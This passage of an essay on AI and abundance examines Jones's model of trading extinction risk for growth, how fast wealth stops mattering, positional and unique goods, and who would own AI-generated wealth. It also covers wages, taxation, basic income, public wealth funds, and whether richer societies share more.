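### Curvature and the price of risk

How fast extra wealth stops mattering also determines how much danger is worth accepting for growth. The economist Charles Jones has built a simple model of this choice. In a 2023 talk for Markus Academy, he said AI differs from nuclear technology because its risk of extinction comes with incredible potential benefits.

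In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how many years to run powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. The planner picks the number of years that maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of the survivors.

The calculation needs a value for being alive at all, since extinction would end life itself. Jones uses estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. In the formula above, this adds 6 to *u*, so extinction is worth 0 and life at today's standard of living is worth 6.

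With γ = 1, another year of AI always adds 0.1 units of utility, because a 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same at any income. It also brings a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies, which is an expected loss of 1 per cent of total utility. The planner stops when this loss equals the gain, which happens when total utility reaches 10. By then 40 years have passed, consumption has risen 55-fold, and the chance that everybody has died is 33 per cent.

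With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The growth rate and the yearly extinction risk are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the curvature, γ.

The last column of the table uses the same numbers to show the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in a single gamble that would bring either unlimited consumption or extinction.

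| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted | Largest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | anything short of certainty |
| 1.26 | 13 | 3.7-fold | 12% | 39% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% | 14% |

Anyone who thinks wealth quickly stops mattering should therefore be unwilling to risk much for more of it. An optimist who cites a high γ to show that a little wealth is enough for everyone can't also argue that the promise of vast wealth justifies hurrying.

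But Jones finds that if AI also cured diseases and lowered death rates, people would accept far larger risks even when γ is high. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so high curvature no longer makes people as cautious.

The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that society can decide collectively about AI, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". The simple version also gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent from being born, and counting them would make the planner far more careful.

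Setting the value of extinction at zero also changes the earlier example. At γ = 1.26, a living standard of 100 is worth 8.7 units and a living standard of a million is worth 9.7. The 0.01 per cent share therefore gives people 89 per cent of the value they could get from total wealth, up from 72 per cent, only because the calculation now counts the value of what they already have.

### From today's incomes to a thousand times more

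A thousand times today's average would be about $14 million per person per year. Hardly anyone in the studies above had an income close to that. Layard and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 5 per cent of incomes, where they could find no clear relationship with happiness. Arslan could say little about incomes above $200,000. Researchers are therefore fitting a curve to incomes that vary perhaps thirtyfold and using it to predict the effect of a thousandfold or millionfold increase.

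Life-satisfaction surveys cannot settle how fast extra wealth stops mattering, because their scale has a maximum. Suppose a country averages 7.5 out of 10 and gains 0.9 points each time its income doubles. It would reach 10 after fewer than three doublings, at about seven times its present income. Beyond that, its average could not rise even if people's lives kept improving. The richest people today already seem to be so near the top of the scale that they could hardly report an improvement if one came. In an American survey reported by the Daily Herald, 90 per cent of the richest 1 per cent called themselves very or completely satisfied with their lives, and practically none called themselves dissatisfied.

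A deeper problem is that everyone in these surveys, rich or poor, was choosing from the same goods. Money stops helping partly because there is nothing further to buy. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infected abscess. Antibiotics, which did not exist then, would probably cure it today. If AI produces goods as new to us as antibiotics would have been to him, the curves measured now may badly understate what wealth will be able to do.

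That reply is weaker than it looks, because antibiotics are cheap. An invention that costs little to make raises the value of a small share as well as a large one, and the argument from abundance depends on this. A new good would restore the value of great wealth if people kept benefiting as they spent more on it. Bostrom raised this possibility in *Astronomical Waste*, where he questioned whether extra resources beyond some level would make little difference to people, since they might have found new and expensive ways to improve their well-being.

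Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe what some of those routes might be. They focus on digital minds, but note that humans who altered their brains or moved their minds onto computers might share some of the benefits. If a digital mind ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, and doubling its speed would at first take only about twice the hardware. Engineers might also remove the boredom and tolerance that make pleasures fade, or create kinds of happiness that a human brain can't produce.

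If people could buy experienced years in proportion to their wealth, γ would be close to zero for that purchase. A person with 0.01 per cent of the resources would get 0.01 per cent of the years, so the calculation that made a small share look like nearly everything would no longer apply. Whether this matters depends on whether people would want those years, and on whether a person could move onto a computer and still be the same person, which philosophers dispute. Someone might be glad of a thousand years but indifferent to a million, in which case extra wealth would still stop mattering, but at a much higher level. If neither the years nor anything like them appeals to people, the estimates from today's incomes are the best evidence available. They put γ between about 1 and 1.4, and over that range a living standard of 100 could be worth from a third to more than four-fifths as much as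 a living standard of a million.

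## Sorting wants that plenty can meet from wants it cannot

A single figure for curvature averages over everything people buy, including things that could be supplied to everyone at little cost and things that no amount of spending could supply to everyone. The economist John Maynard Keynes tried to separate the two in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930).

### Keynes's forecast

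Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. Absolute needs might soon be met well enough that people would rather put their remaining energy into something other than getting richer. He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. By then, barring major wars or population growth, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so.

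Keynes proposed a 15-hour week because he expected most people, out of habit, to need some work to be content. He suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

Incomes rose roughly as much as Keynes expected, but working hours fell much less than he expected. British output per person in 2001 was 3.7 times its 1930 level, according to figures quoted by the blog Social Democracy for the 21st Century (2014). Oisín Gilmore's OECD study of manufacturing in 120 countries found that the working week fell from 60–90 hours in the nineteenth century to about 40 now, and that the decline stalled from the 1950s and 60s. Our World in Data (2024) puts the average for workers in rich countries at 25 to 35 hours a week, counting holidays.

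One explanation is that people spent the gains on relative needs. Nick Bostrom, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), says that "greed has triumphed over sloth" and that people used much of their extra wealth to outdo their neighbours.

People would probably have kept working long hours even if nobody had cared how they compared with their neighbours. Suppose hourly pay rises eightfold and a worker cuts the week from 48 hours to 15. Income then rises only 2.5 times. At a curvature (γ) of 1.26, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much as before, but an hour's work brings in eight times as many dollars, so the last hour of work is about 2.5 times as worthwhile. Unless free time had also become more valuable, the worker would stop at 15 hours only if γ were about 2.3 or higher. The failure of the forecast of a 15-hour week is therefore evidence against a high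 γ, but only weak evidence about how much people care about rank.

### Three questions for sorting wants

Keynes's two classes have no obvious place for a pilgrim who wants a shrine that another faith also claims, or for someone who would always take another thousand years of life. Three questions sort wants more fully:

1. Does the want concern how other people live, or one particular thing that somebody else also wants? If so, people's wants can clash however much there is of everything else.
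2. Would the person still be satisfied if everyone else had just as much? If not, the want is for a *positional good*, whose value depends on having more or better than others.
3. Would a limited amount of resources satisfy the person almost completely? If so, the want is *satiable*. If not, it never levels off, as with a want for ever more years of bliss, copies of oneself or galaxies.

People can want one object for several reasons, so the questions apply to each reason rather than to the object. A family may want a house because it is warm, because it is bigger than the one next door, and because it stands where their grandmother was born. Plenty can meet the first of these wants but not the other two.

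The third question has no clear answer for many everyday wants, because the survey estimates of γ are close to the dividing line of 1.

### Health, comfort and time

Some wants can be fully met, after which more wealth adds nothing. Once a patient's back is cured, more money can't cure it further, and heating a room from a comfortable 21 degrees to 40 doesn't improve it. Abundance does most for wants like these, and a small share of it is enough to meet them.

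Abundance can meet only part of the want for time. It can free people from work they don't want, which is most of what being short of time means today, but it also gives them more things worth doing in a day of the same length. The want for health can be satisfied if someone asks for eighty more good years, but not if they ask never to die.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets Hirsch as meaning a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as a beach, an Old Master painting or a top job.

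On this account, growth can cause trouble even if nobody cares about status. It gives more people the money for a house by the sea, but the coast stays the same length. Either people crowd in and spoil it, or the richest outbid everyone else. Entry requirements for top jobs rise, so people study for more years to compete for the same posts. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) repeats Hirsch's image of a circus crowd, in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

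Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a limited supply but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy. Transformative AI lends some support to that criticism. Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters only if people have no good substitute, and machines that could build new coastline, or a convincing virtual one, would provide substitutes for many goods whose supply is now fixed. Schooling, however, might become more positional. Hirsch's son Donald points out in *Note Biografiche* that education is only partly positional, because it makes everyone more productive as well as ranking them. If AI did nearly all the work, schooling would add little to output, and ranking people would become a larger part of its role.

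In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the economist Robert Frank also uses "positional" for goods whose value depends heavily on comparison with what others have. He describes two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. The second is between four weeks' holiday where others have six and two weeks where others have one. He reports that most people pick the smaller house and the longer holiday. He concludes that housing is positional and holidays are not, so people spend too much on houses and take too little leisure, much as rival countries overspend on weapons.

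The answers prove less than that. Suppose a person's benefit is

ln(own amount) − *p* × ln(others' amount),

where *p* is the weight they give to comparison. If everyone's amount doubles together, they keep only 1 − *p* of the gain they would get from doubling alone. Picking the smaller house requires a *p* above 0.26, and picking the longer holiday requires a *p* below 0.39. Someone with a *p* of 0.3 for both would give both of the usual answers, so the contrast may come from the numbers in the questions. Surveys built to measure the difference do find one, however. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a Swedish study in which income and cars were highly positional while leisure and car safety were not, and another study that found considerable positionality for holidays and insurance too.

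Frank cites American house sizes among his evidence from behaviour. Between 1980 and 2001 the median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet to over 2,100, more than twice the increase that ordinary theory predicts from the median earner's income. He thinks the rich built bigger houses, which changed what the people just below them thought acceptable, and so on down the income scale. Cheaper credit could also explain some of the growth.

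*The McMansion Effect* combines surveys of homeowners with data on three million suburban houses, and finds that people became less satisfied with their own homes when very large ones went up in their county. Their satisfaction with the neighbourhood did not fall, and the effect depended on how close the big houses were to a road, where people would see them.

On the other side, Outside the Beltway's *Relative Deprivation and the Housing Market* reports a test by the economist Alex Tabarrok in Northern Virginia. Similar houses sold for more in expensive neighbourhoods, the opposite of what we would expect if buyers paid to outrank their neighbours. But expensive neighbourhoods tend to have better schools, and Frank himself argues that families strain their budgets to buy big houses partly to get their children into those schools. Buyers can therefore pay extra to live near rich neighbours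 and still mind how big those neighbours' houses are.

More output cannot create more high ranks. If everyone wants to be in the top tenth, nine in ten will fail, even if output rises a hundredfold. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. If one builds a 200-metre yacht and the other a 210-metre one, the first has to build again to win, and economic growth only lets them build longer yachts. Agreeing to build smaller ones would save resources without changing who wins, and Frank proposes taxes for the same purpose. Wanting rank can also discourage people from sharing, since giving money away lowers their place among the rich.

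### Human-made and exclusive goods

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that AI will change which things are scarce without ending scarcity. He opens with the coffee chain Starbucks, which spent years automating its shops, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and good seats had led more customers to stay. Imas points out that before factories separated products from their makers, buyers knew the weaver or the baker, and the purchase was partly social. If machines can make any such product cheaply, he expects the human part to be what is scarce. According to Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, Imas also expects the demand for status to move to the human part, because people want what is scarce and what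 others want.

One coffee chain is weak evidence for a forecast about a whole economy, and the seats may have mattered more than the baristas. Chess is a better example. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that interest in the game has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so people still care about human play when a machine is plainly superior. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites live music as a sign of the same shift, with a record 159 million people attending Live Nation shows in 2025. But record attendance also means that the industry supplied more places, so the total supply of concerts is not fixed.

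Individual attention is more limited, because an hour of a teacher's undivided attention takes an hour of the teacher's time. If people give each other ten hours a week on average, they also receive ten hours on average, so nobody has to go without. But someone can have twenty full-time human servants only if at least nineteen other people have none. Abundance would probably make servants harder to find, because people who already have nearly everything would need a very good reason to do the work. A modest want for human company or human-made things can therefore be satisfied, but it becomes positional when the point is to have what others can't.

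### Other people's lives and unique things

People vote and fight over how strangers live, so anyone who makes a claim about satisfying everyone's preferences has to specify whether it covers preferences about other people's lives as well as their own.

Abundance helps resolve a conflict when it provides a substitute that suits both sides. Meat grown without animals could satisfy both people who want steak and people who want a world without slaughterhouses. Abundance doesn't help when one side objects to the act itself. If one person wants to redesign their child's genes and another thinks nobody should, no quantity of goods will satisfy both. Abundance may produce more of these disputes, because it lets people do things nobody could do before.

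The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is sacred to both Jews and Muslims, and there is only one. A perfect replica would be easy to build in an abundant world, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants the place itself. Abundance would give each side more to offer the other in exchange, but it would also make those offers less tempting, because both sides would already have plenty.

Particular people are irreplaceable in a similar way. Bostrom told Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that replacing a child's parent with an indistinguishable robot that was better at parenting would still lose the value of continuing that relationship. Wealth also can't settle the conflict between two people who want to marry the same person.

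### Wants that never level off

Suppose someone can choose between a thousand years of happy life for certain and a coin toss for two thousand years or none. Most people would take the certain thousand. Someone who values each extra year as much as the last would be indifferent, and a small share of the resources would never come close to satisfying them.

Someone who wants to collect galaxies need not care about rank, and might be delighted for everyone else to have more. Plenty helps the collector enormously, but each additional galaxy is worth as much to them as the last, and there are only so many to share.

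Nobody knows how common these wants are, since nobody can yet buy a second thousand years of life. Even if they are rare, they could matter a great deal, because a few owners who have them could use up everything other people leave over. Some people also have these wants on behalf of others, such as wanting to create as many happy lives as possible.

### What a solved world could still lack

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that AI goes well and technology can do almost anything, and asks what people would still be missing. His "solved world" need not satisfy every preference, since two people who each want the longest yacht cannot both have it. His main worry is that people might lack purpose.

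In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. *Shallow redundancy* is the end of paid work, which Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could handle. *Deep redundancy* is the loss of any practical reason to do things for yourself, because, for example, tiny robots could exercise your body while you sleep and an AI could edit a language into your brain. Keynes had a milder version of this worry. He viewed the coming age of leisure with "dread" because people had trained for so long to strive and not to enjoy.

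Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks critics dismiss too easily, and adds rich experiences such as beauty and understanding. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. For those who find such goals fake, he suggests that a friend might want them to do something in person, which gives them a real reason to do it. Traditions work in a similar way, because a robot can't keep up a family ritual on the family's behalf.

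Hammerton finds the case incomplete. Under the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and redundant people produce none. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He also suggests that great pleasure might make up for less meaning, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom never says how to weigh the two.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* suggests that even sport probably would not survive, because a weightlifting contest would hold little interest if a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after two years' training.

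Plenty can make the want to be needed harder to satisfy. A person is needed only if someone else lacks something that person can supply. If everybody's other wants were met, people would need one another for very little except the love and loyalty they want from particular people.

### Separate communities and rankings

People do not all have to live by the same rules or compete in the same contest. Willemyns, replying to Imas, discusses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everyone constantly rates everyone else, and blames its horrors on the use of a single overall ranking. In real life, a person can be admired as a baker and ignored as a singer.

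This reply is stronger than it may look, because if each person belongs to 20 clubs of 20 members, there are as many clubs as people, and so enough first places for everyone to have one. Frank also says that people compare themselves mainly with those around them. Abundance would give them time for the clubs and space for the communities. Astral Codex Ten discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without utopian technology, where a climber could really die, and raises the possibility that such a world might have its own Amish, who would grow corn and go hungry if the crop failed.

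Separating into different clubs fails when people care which club they lead. The best chess player in a village knows there is a national champion. People rank the clubs, and a place in the most admired one is a positional good again. Separation also can't satisfy wants about what happens in other communities. Someone who believes that eating animals is a grave wrong will not be content with a village of vegetarians while people in the next village still eat meat. Children do not choose the community they grow up in, so outsiders will have views on how it treats them. Two faiths cannot both have the same hill to themselves, and communities that want as much as possible will compete for energy and land as individuals would.

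Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen in the dangerous zones when a climber who chose real risk falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. Rescuing the climber would mean the danger was never real, but refusing would mean letting somebody die who wants to live.

### What "almost everyone's preferences" can cover

Plenty could give nearly everyone health, comfort, freedom from unwanted work and most of what people now buy to use. It could also provide many goods that are scarce today only because nobody can make a substitute, and a fair amount of other people's time. It cannot give everyone high rank, sole possession of the same shrine, a world where strangers behave the way each person wants, or as many galaxies as possible.

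How much abundance leaves unmet depends on how much people care about the things it cannot provide. Suppose satisfaction from rank rises evenly from zero at the bottom to 100 per cent at the top. The average is then always 50 per cent, however rich everyone is. If rank makes up a fifth of what people want for themselves, average satisfaction can't exceed 90 per cent, even when they have everything else. If it makes up two-fifths, the limit is 80 per cent. Hirsch expected the share to grow as people met their basic needs, but nobody has measured it among people who have everything else.

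So premise 3, that a small part of output could give almost everyone nearly everything they want for themselves, is believable for wants that a limited amount can satisfy and that don't depend on what others have or do. An optimist also has to show that most people care little about their other wants before calling the result universal satisfaction.

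## Checking who would own the wealth

If output rose a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would be enough to give everyone $14,000, today's average income. But if one person in a hundred owned everything and kept all the output, the other 99 would have nothing, even though output would still average $1.4 million per person.

People already fail to make a cheaper transfer, which would bring everyone up to $3 a day. Roughly 800 million people live on less than that. If they fall short by $1 a day on average, making up the difference would cost about $290 billion a year, or a quarter of 1 per cent of world output. Part of the failure is due to war and corruption, which can stop donors from getting money to the people who need it. An optimist can add that today's taxpayers still have many unmet wants of their own, and that people a hundred times richer would have fewer.

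### What share the transfer would take

Giving everyone today's average income would take half of output if output doubled and a tenth if it rose tenfold. The blogger Scott Alexander uses this arithmetic in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* to reassure well-off people who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass" after AI. Americans already redistribute about 25 per cent of income through government and 2 per cent through charity, so he expects society to manage the 1 per cent or less that a much richer economy would need to redistribute.

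The same calculation shows that sharing would take the largest fraction of output at the start. If wages collapsed when output had only doubled, replacing everyone's income would take half of that output. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries hit may have a very bad time before the economy has grown much, and that their savings may run out before things improve.

National borders are a bigger problem for his comparison, because Americans redistribute mostly to other Americans. Suppose world output rose a hundredfold and all of it came from the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. A quarter of that output, split equally among Americans, would give each about $8 million a year. If Americans sent 0.3 per cent of the total abroad, roughly the share of income that rich countries have given in aid, everyone else would get about $4,400 a year each, on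 top of whatever they could still earn.

### Wages when AI does the work

Most people now get their share of output by working. If an AI can do a job equally well, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs. Wages for such jobs therefore can't stay above the AI's price, which could eventually fall close to the cost of electricity.

Economists often answer that people would still have a *comparative advantage*: even if AI is better at everything, total output is highest when people do the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and crops turn at most about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes a field that catches about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same field, at 20 per cent efficiency, would produce 2,000 watts,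 enough for 100 AI workers if each used 20 watts, as a human brain does. If land became scarce, a person would have to earn as much as those 100 AI workers combined to compete with them for the field. Factories that made food from electricity would narrow the gap, and land is nowhere near that scarce today.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why this didn't happen with earlier machines. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. So when the rich built more machines, each extra machine earned less, while the workers who operated them became more valuable and their wages rose. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past because machines needed workers,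 but will probably be right about a future in which robots can operate the machines.

If some essential tasks still needed people, wages for those tasks could soar. But these tasks are also the weak links that would hold back output, which is why many economists expect modest growth. An optimist therefore can't rely on full automation to produce the wealth and also on wages to spread it.

### Who owns the machines

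When wages stop mattering, people's income depends on what they own. According to Trammell, the wealthiest 1 per cent of US households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Alexander points out that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if it grew a hundredfold with the economy, but 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

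Economists measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and the highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell suggests that income inequality might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. One reason is that poorer owners hold much of their wealth as houses, which robots have little use for. Another is that a growing share of business value belongs to companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

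Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers far more productive. Trammell expects this faster growth to slow or end when production no longer needs workers.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticizes the forecast for mixing several questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Against forecasts of this kind, *On owning galaxies* expresses doubt that today's property rights would survive such a change, and if they didn't, owning shares would protect nobody.

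Premise 4, the claim that almost everyone does receive enough, could be true even if inequality were extreme. A world in which the poorest person has $140,000 a year can still have a Gini coefficient close to 1. But the premise does require somebody to keep funding a high minimum income.

### Bargaining power

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay arguing that AI will make existing wealth matter more than ever. According to that essay, governments have shared wealth partly out of self-interest. A strong economy needed educated workers with a good deal of freedom. Those workers could strike, and once they had power they demanded democracy and then a share of the wealth. A state whose factories and army run on AI would have much less to fear from strikes and less to gain from educating people.

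In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman was not worried about unemployment in democracies. Governments already redistribute a large share of output, about half in some places, and keeping that share fixed would make people hundreds of times richer as output grew. He imagined voters who could either earn $500,000 a year by working or receive $100 million from taxes on land and natural resources, and thought they would overwhelmingly vote for the taxes. High taxes would also do less damage than they do now, because a government could auction the use of natural resources without discouraging anyone from producing them.

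He was much less confident about dictatorships. They would no longer need their people as soldiers, police or taxpayers, and some already keep oil money for a small elite. Robotic police might obey only the ruler, and later generations might find that hard to change. He thinks the freedom to emigrate would limit the harm, since a callous regime might lose little by letting people leave.

Dutch companies make the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the leading AI countries need something from the Netherlands. Because such bargaining power can expire, Shulman thinks the Netherlands and other allies should ask now for treaty guarantees of a share in the benefits. He also wants countries to agree in advance how to divide the oceans and space, which belong to no state and contain most of the resources.

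Trammell thinks people could keep some power without being useful, because the ability to cause destruction also gives them influence. A critic commenting on his essay replied that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on computers. If the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people and to watch them more closely. The reply seems essentially right to me, and it makes elections and law a better foundation for people's power than the threat of destruction.

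### Whether a little goodwill is enough

One answer to the loss of bargaining power is that people wouldn't need any, because owners could be generous while losing almost nothing. Suppose an owner lives at 10,000 times today's average standard and gives away 1 per cent. With a curvature of 1, the owner loses 0.01 units of benefit. The gift could double the living standard of 100 people at today's average, for a total gain of about 69 units. The owner would make the gift even if they valued a stranger's welfare only about one seven-thousandth as much as their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth to people who have less.

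The total amount given also depends on how much wealth the generous people have. If American billionaires hold $7 trillion, 1 per cent of it is less than $9 for each person on Earth. Their fortunes would have to grow about 1,600-fold for 1 per cent to provide a single payment of $14,000 each.

Generous owners would also fall behind the others in wealth. Someone who gives away 1 per cent of their wealth every year, but otherwise earns the same return as a non-giver, has 37 per cent as much after a century and less than 1 per cent as much after five centuries. Trammell argues more generally that the future belongs to those who save the most. The givers' fortunes might still grow enormously, so they could keep supporting everyone else even as their share of the world's wealth shrank.

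People who live on gifts also depend on the giver's approval. A worker who offends one employer can look for another, but someone whose whole income comes from a single government or foundation has no other source to turn to. Even generous owners could make payments conditional on loyalty or good behaviour.

### Why growth has not ended poverty

Some sceptics think a basic income would disappoint even if governments paid it. Productivity has risen perhaps a hundredfold since most people farmed, yet many people in rich countries still work exhausting hours for bosses they can't afford to leave. Having plenty of most things doesn't make up for lacking one necessity. For example, a family with full wardrobes and several phones can still lose its home.

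Higher prices for whatever is scarce might then absorb a basic income. If 100 families compete for 90 flats and each family receives another $1,000 a month, landlords can raise the rent and ten families will still have no flat. Building ten more flats would solve the problem, and AI should make building cheap, so the objection is strongest where planning laws or nature limit the supply.

The historical record is better than the sceptics' argument suggests. About three in four people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and about one in ten does now. But this took two centuries, during which employers needed workers.

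### Basic income, public funds and shares

A *basic income* is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They reported better wellbeing and worked about as much as others. Trials like these are evidence about what people do with the money, but they can't test premise 4, because outside funders paid for a limited time in an economy that still needed workers.

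Paying for a basic income after full automation would require different taxes. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of income and are taxed at 30 per cent, while income from capital is taxed at 15 per cent. The government then collects 24 per cent of all income. If wages vanish and the rates stay the same, it collects 15 per cent. That would still be $210,000 per person after a hundredfold rise in income, if the government taxed the whole world and shared the money equally.

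But owners can move their capital to avoid tax. Trammell describes an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment into the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, but after only a year at a 100 per cent return. Trammell therefore thinks that limiting inequality would require a tax on capital that nearly all countries agreed to, and he expects agreement to become harder as the rewards for breaking it grow.

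Shulman favours taxing natural resources because land can't move. Trammell objects that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and may not earn a much larger share for a long time, so taxing them can't stop inequality from growing. But if output grew a hundredfold, 5 per cent of it would be $70,000 per person. That would do much to support the argument from abundance, which requires that everyone have enough, not that wealth be equal.

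The alternative to taxing income later is to give people ownership early, which some call *predistribution*. *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, the transcript of an October 2025 panel, discusses predistribution and the practical limits of basic income. In a *public wealth fund*, the state holds the assets and pays citizens from the returns.

American politicians of both parties took up the idea in 2026. Senior officials were reportedly considering stakes in the leading AI companies (Chen, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, 2026), and Donald Trump spoke of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Altman reportedly suggested that the leading companies each give 5 per cent of their equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A bill in Congress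 would take half and put it in a fund with votes and board seats. The fund would pay the public directly as its holdings grew, but companies could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026, summarising a congressional report). In a July poll, most Americans supported handing over half the stock (Tilo, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, 2026).

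Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed the half share, values it at $7 trillion. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) quotes that figure while arguing against the plan. The table shows what each stake would pay 340 million Americans if the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year and both plans covered the same companies.

| Public stake | Value now | Value per American | Yearly payment now | Yearly payment after a hundredfold rise in value |
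|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 trillion | $2,100 | $82 | $8,200 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $21,000 | $820 | $82,000 |

Altman's version would leave Americans well below today's world average income even after a hundredfold rise. If the fund paid everyone on Earth, the half share would come to about $3,500 each. A fund could pay out much more than 4 per cent if returns were very high, as Trammell expects.

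A government that pays its citizens out of public stakes in AI companies also has a reason to protect those companies' profits, including from safety rules. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

Giving shares to individuals would make the income harder for a later government to take away. But people can sell shares. After Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* similarly argues that the rich end up in control of resources in space only if the rules let people trade claims to them. A ban on selling would keep ownership spread out, but it would also stop people from using their wealth as they choose.

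### Signs that the link is failing

The share of income going to capital is the most direct measure. It has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries for most of their history, though a recent figure for American businesses outside farming reached 44 per cent. A steady climb beyond that would mean people were ceasing to share in the gains through their wages. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, covers an earlier signal, whether machines are becoming able to reproduce themselves without human labour.

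Another sign is a benefit that rises with prices instead of output. Shulman's reassurance depends on governments continuing to redistribute the same *share* of a growing economy. A payment of $14,000 linked only to prices would be 1 per cent of output per person after a hundredfold rise and 0.1 per cent after a thousandfold rise, and its recipients would be no better off in the second case than in the first.

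Companies and governments can also revise or delay promises to share wealth as it grows. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their stake and assigned the rest to a nonprofit, but at the end of 2024 it announced plans for a different structure, and an investor described "a lot of talk" of removing the cap. Taiwan's president announced a national wealth fund in May 2025, and the economy grew by 8.76 per cent that year. *Taiwan's proposed sovereign wealth fund should give every citizen a share* (Prochazka, 2026) reports that by mid-July 2026 the government had published neither a law to create the fund nor a rule on what citizens would receive.

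## Testing whether richer societies become more tolerant

If people lose the bargaining power that paid work gives them, much depends on whether owners and voters want to share. Premise 5 of the argument from abundance is that people become more tolerant and humane as their societies grow richer, which is a reason to expect that owners and voters will want to share. People in rich countries do give more tolerant answers in opinion surveys than people in poor ones, but it is much harder to tell whether wealth is the cause.

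### Inglehart's theory

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested, from only one year of surveys in six countries, that prosperity was changing what Europeans wanted from politics, one generation at a time. His *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) checked the prediction against 35 years of data and restated the two hypotheses behind it.

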